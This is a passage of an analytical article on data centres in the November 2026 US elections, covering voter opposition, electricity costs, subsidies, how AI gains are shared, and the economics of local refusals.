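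Several winners of statewide races also wanted restrictions. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) lists the governors-elect of Texas, Georgia and Maine among those who had called for a moratorium or pause on construction. In Georgia, Democrats won control of the electricity price regulator for the first time since 1996. Leading the Future, a political fund whose donors include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, spent millions with its allies but achieved little.

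But Ruddock warns that a single issue rarely decides a statewide race. Voters were also angry about grocery prices, corruption and immigration raids, and Trump was very unpopular. Democrats who promised to stop data centres might have won anyway. The Senate race in Michigan shows how hard it is to isolate the issue's effect. The Republican Mike Rogers said Amodei's warning had convinced him that "we must slow down development", and he lost. His opponent, Abdul El-Sayed, supported a local moratorium and federal regulation of data centres, so neither candidate clearly supported fast growth.

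The results still count against the idea that AI growth protects a government. The economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the quarter before the election, yet the president's party lost control of Congress. The president's party usually loses seats in midterms, and high prices hurt it this time, but many voters evidently did not feel they were living through a boom.

### Who gains and who pays

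One reason is that much of the gain goes to shareholders. The richest tenth of American households own shares worth about $2.6 million on average, while the poorer half own about $6,000. If AI raised all share prices by 10%, the average household in the richest tenth would gain about $260,000 and the average in the poorer half about $600, mostly in retirement accounts. Construction workers also gain, as do taxpayers in a few places like Loudoun County, but most Americans live far from any large data centre.

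Electricity bills affect far more people. PJM runs the power grid for 67 million people between New Jersey and Illinois. In 2025 its independent monitor attributed $9.3 billion of extra costs in a single year to data centres. That is about $140 per person, or $560 for a family of four, although businesses pay part of it directly. A poorer family could therefore lose about as much to higher electricity costs in one year as it gained from rising share prices.

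Some of the blame that voters put on data centres for higher electricity bills is probably misplaced. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that growing demand had tended to lower electricity prices in the years before 2025, because utilities could spread the cost of the grid over more sales. Bills also rise because of storms, old equipment and expensive gas. Still, 65% of the 1,397 adults in a March 2026 Quinnipiac poll, reported by Texas Scorecard, opposed a data centre in their community, with 72% citing electricity costs and 64% water use. Neighbours also complain about the constant hum of cooling fans.

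Public subsidies make the bargain look worse. One projection puts the cost of Texas's sales-tax exemption for data centres at $3.3 billion. An organiser in El Paso told Ruddock that rural voters linked this money to the closure of their schools. James Talarico, who won the Senate race in Texas, had called for ending the exemption.

Nearly eight in ten Americans also expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next decade, while only 6% expect it to increase them, according to a Bentley-Gallup survey reported by Semafor. In a May poll by CBS News (2026), 78% thought AI companies were trying to replace human workers. People who believe this may see a surge in AI investment as a threat, even if it adds to GDP. In February, YouGov (2026) found that a majority already thought companies were investing too much in AI.

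The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that small groups with a lot at stake usually defeat large groups whose members each have little at stake, because small groups are easier to organise. AI companies fit his description, and they have done well in Washington. They had less of an advantage in local votes, since residents did not need lobbyists and often had a specific building to oppose. Meta has tried to spread the gains by promising $1 billion for teachers, police and fire services near its data centres. OpenAI is courting state and local officials.

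However, voters who give a government no credit for an AI boom could still punish it for a bust, since a fall in share prices also destroys jobs among people who own no shares. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that majorities in the AP-NORC poll said growing the economy should be a high priority for the government's AI policy, though fewer said so than wanted to keep AI under human control. Sacks may therefore be right that a recession would be more unpopular than AI, even if he overestimated how popular AI-driven growth would be.

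### A local building and a frontier model

Most people who vote against a data centre object to its electricity use, water use and noise, not to frontier training. Those objections would apply equally if the computers hosted shopping websites. *The Infrastructure Divide* (2026), a study of Reddit discussions, describes acceptance as conditional on costs, benefits and local circumstances. A developer that paid for its own power station and used little water could therefore win over some opponents without changing the models it trained.

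A pause on training might also disappoint these voters, because existing data centres would keep running and bills would fall only if companies built fewer new ones. Politicians who want a pause can try to unite both groups in a coalition, as Sanders does by combining AI safety, jobs and electricity prices in one bill. But the coalition could break up if companies or governors met the local demands, which is roughly what Shapiro's order and Meta's fund are meant to do.

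When a town refuses a data centre, the country also loses very little growth, because the developer can usually build elsewhere. Suppose a town rejects a $1 billion project that has a 90% chance of moving to another American town. Virginia's auditors thought that same share of investment would leave the state without a tax break. The town loses the whole project, but the country loses only $100 million of investment on average. If every American town refused, the country would lose the full $1 billion. Under a global pause, projects that depended on training stronger models could not move abroad either.

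The November 2026 voters were therefore willing to give up local revenue, which most poll respondents have not had to do. But many were refusing money their town had never received. Loudoun County already spends its data-centre taxes on schools and roads, so its residents would probably find a similar vote much harder.
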